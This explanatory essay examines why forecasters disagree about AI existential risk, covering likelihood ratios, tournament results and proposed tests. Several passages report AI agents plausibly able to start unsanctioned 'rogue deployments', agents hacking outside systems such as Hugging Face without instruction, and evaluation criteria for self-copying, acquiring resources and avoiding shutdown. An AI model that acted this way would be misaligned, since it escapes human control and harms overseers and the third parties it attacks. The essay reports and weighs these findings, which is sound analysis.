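People can disagree after seeing the same evidence even if they interpret it identically. The rule for updating a probability is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the risk is real than if it isn't. For simplicity, "real" here means that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises those odds to 2.5, which is a probability of about 71%. The same evidence raises a probability of 0.12% to only about 1.2%.

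| Evidence | Starting at 20% | Starting at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times likelier if the risk is real | 71% | 1.2% |
| Three independent pieces of that strength | 99.6% | 55% |
| Ten times likelier if the risk is not real | 2.4% | 0.012% |

The concerned person starts at 20% and the skeptic at 0.12%, so one strong piece of alarming evidence would widen the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 70, even if both reason correctly. A strong piece of reassuring evidence would nearly close it. To reach 50%, the concerned person needs evidence that is 4 times as likely if AI will cause an existential catastrophe as if it won't, while the skeptic needs evidence that is more than 800 times as likely. The skeptic can need that much evidence without being stubborn, but should be very sure that 0.12% was a sensible starting estimate.

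People also disagree about whether the same evidence should make them more or less worried. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. Across both groups, ten people said such growth would make them more worried, eight less worried, and four neither. Some thought it would mean AI was becoming dangerously powerful, while others thought AI could hardly produce so much wealth unless people had learned to control it.

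One question, whether AI would supply the key parts of a solution to one of several famous mathematics problems by 2030, has effectively been answered already. The list included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, and Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis appears to meet the condition. The concerned group had given this a 10% chance and the skeptics 20%. The median skeptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the median concerned participant expected to put it at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. By these forecasts, the gap between them should now be only about four percentage points narrower than if AI had solved none of these problems, almost entirely because the concerned group would be less worried.

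The scores are only a rough guide to what would change people's minds, because people do not forecast their own future opinions very reliably. The median concerned participant who spent ten minutes on the question about two growing disasters expected to put the risk at 37% if those disasters happened. After an hour's work on the same question, the median was 17%. Concerned participants tended to say that new AI policies would hardly change their views, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because governments had begun to respond.

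### The strongest crux

The finding about dangerous abilities was the best way to reduce disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The second most common, an AI that writes better AI-writing software and deploys it without permission, was best for seven pairs.

The question named ARC Evals, the organization now called METR, or any project with similar aims. For a yes, it must conclude by December 31, 2030 that the most advanced models can do all of the following:

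- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help
- acquire the resources they need effectively
- successfully avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild"

The evaluators must demonstrate this in real conditions or a close simulation. The median skeptic gave it a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

If evaluators found that an AI model had dangerous abilities, the median skeptic's estimate of existential risk would rise tenfold, to 1%. The median concerned participant's estimate would stay at about 25%, partly because that group disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was close, while others would be encouraged that evaluators had caught the problem in time. One skeptic objected that a model might only barely have the abilities, might never use them to hurt anyone, and would probably prompt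 people to strengthen their defenses.

METR has since published a finding that comes fairly close. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how it assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people knowing.

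This does not meet the wording, because starting a small unauthorized operation inside a company is easier than surviving outside one while people try to shut it down, and "plausibly" is weaker than a demonstration. The break-ins of summer 2026 don't meet it either. They showed that agents could get access and passwords, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported that a model had tried to avoid being switched off.

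The question is still open, but a skeptic who gave it a 1% chance in 2023 should give it a higher one now, because agents have shown some of the required skills with four years left.

Participants in the experiment also estimated the chance that developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after it sought power in one of several listed ways, such as hacking on its own initiative. The median skeptic said 5% and the median concerned participant said 30%. Such a case may already have occurred, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Whether OpenAI's response counts depends on what the model had cost, and on whether stopping a test or pausing training amounts to disabling a system.

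### Agreement over a thousand years

Events by 2030 explained little of the disagreement, so Rosenberg and colleagues also looked at what participants expected later. They found four main differences:

- how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than people in all relevant areas
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living person will remain difficult for an advanced AI
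- how well society will respond to the danger

Both groups thought AI would probably become powerful this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

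Skeptics gave several reasons for this delay. People might still be needed for many unusual but important tasks, as has happened with driverless cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software. Society might also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned.

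The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the disagreement between the two groups. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, both groups' median forecasts were higher than for extinction, but they remained far apart, at 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the concerned group.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the organizers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives each group's median probability. Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole period.

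| When AI causes at least one such outcome | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics' 30% estimate included outcomes from which people could recover, so it was not an estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Nor can anyone accurately forecast the year 3000. Still, the skeptics evidently thought AI could be harmful. They expected serious harm to come later, when people would have had more time to prepare.

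Several participants in this experiment also considered their own estimates alarming. One member of the skeptical group wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance. That person would disagree with anyone who dismisses the subject. So evidence that changes someone's estimate may not change what they want to do.

### Whether good forecasters deserve more trust

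Finding out which side predicts AI better might help settle the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the extinction estimates of 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters, offers a partial test. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

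Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows how likely they had considered the results that AI went on to achieve.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

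The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Superforecasters gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. The experts, who were more worried about AI, also forecast more accurately on this small set of questions.

But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, for example. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

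Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. So far, a good short-term record is no reason to prefer one person's extinction estimate to another's.

This is a weak test, since few of the 38 questions concerned AI and all had answers within about three years. The errors about AI do matter for timing, so a skeptic whose 0.38% estimate in 2022 relied on slow progress should now give a higher figure. But underestimating a mathematics score is little evidence of whether AI will develop dangerous goals or whether people will keep it under control.

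More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Common ground in 2025

People can agree on what to do without agreeing on what will happen. The scenario *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* made nearly opposite predictions. The *AI 2027* side expected AI to transform the world within a decade, possibly through superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected steady economic growth of the kind earlier technologies brought. Yet in November 2025, some authors from both sides listed the points they shared in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

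Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless agreed that alignment was unsolved, so nobody could make AI safe through training alone. They opposed letting AI control critical systems by itself or improve itself without human oversight. They supported transparency from developers, independent audits, and governments that could track the industry. They also accepted that AI might have as much economic impact as the internet and still fail at routine tasks until at least 2029.

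These policies make sense under either forecast, because they have fairly small downsides and would help show which forecast is right. People can support them without supporting a stop to AI development, which would have large downsides if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

The main remaining disagreement was about self-improvement. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side called it "paradigmatic". They expected AI to begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, producing models that would make today's arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Someone who believes this would find little reassurance in a current model's failure at office work. Evidence of diminishing returns in AI research would be much more relevant.

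Narayanan would reportedly move in the other direction if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said this would change his evaluation significantly. The test is better than most because a skeptic chose it and gave it a date, but it is too vague to settle much, since people could reasonably disagree about whether the agents available by December 2026 pass it.

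### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to analyze interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They had the models break each argument into premises and sort these into facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the premises that conflicted.

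Some disagreements follow from others. If two people disagree about how fast AI will improve, they will probably also disagree about whether regulators can keep up. Koçak and colleagues therefore counted only root disagreements, which would remain even if the two people settled everything else. Of these, 40.1% were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts, and 11.1% about values.

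LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and thinks good AI systems would help people recover from the failures of bad ones. He points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves, and argues that countermeasures are no use after a disaster that leaves no second chance.

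Koçak and colleagues summarize the debate as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artifact whose behavior its makers can anticipate, while pessimists see it as a process whose abilities and failures can surprise them. This distinction fits the evidence from 2026 better than a division between philosophers and computer scientists, since OpenAI designed its training and was still surprised by what its agents had learned.

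The percentages may be unreliable because one podcast host chose all the guests, and most of the people in each comparison never debated each other. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 arguments and found that the models had extracted nearly all of them faithfully, but deciding where two arguments truly conflict is harder. The low figure for values applies to disputes about the risk itself, but values matter more when people decide how much to sacrifice to reduce that risk, as Bostrom's two calculations about delaying AI show.

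If the main disagreements are about causes and forecasts, evidence can in principle resolve them, but it is hard to get in time. Waiting for a catastrophe is a poor test, because most concerned people don't expect one soon. Suppose someone in 2023 gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over those 77 years. If nothing had happened by 2030, that person should still give about 18.5%.

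### Tests for the four questions

Better tests look for conditions that would make a catastrophe more or less likely. They work best when people agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Otherwise, a skeptic can dismiss an alarming result as a fixable fault, and a concerned person can dismiss a reassuring one as good behavior prompted by signs of a test. The table lists a pair of proposed observations for each of the four questions in the dispute.

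| Question | Should move skeptics | Should move the concerned | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers build superintelligence with methods now in sight? | Models choose important research directions and do unfamiliar practical work as well as leading experts | Judgment and originality stop improving for several generations despite heavy investment | Models have solved famous mathematical problems, but none of six met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task |
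| Would AI speed up its own improvement? | AI does nearly all the research at a company, and progress keeps accelerating without a matching increase in chips | AI does nearly all the research, and progress still slows down | METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but people still run the research |
| Would such a system escape human direction? | Independent evaluators find that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a laboratory | Increasingly capable models respect limits in real use, including when they have no reason to suspect a test | Agents have broken into outside systems, but evaluators have not reported all three abilities; newer models break limits less often in tests but suspect tests more often |
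| Does the risk deserve attention now? | Safety methods developed on present models also work on much more capable ones, so early work pays off | Such methods repeatedly fail to carry over, or companies fix the dangerous faults without extra funding | Training has reduced some bad behavior, but nobody has measured how much existential risk this removes |
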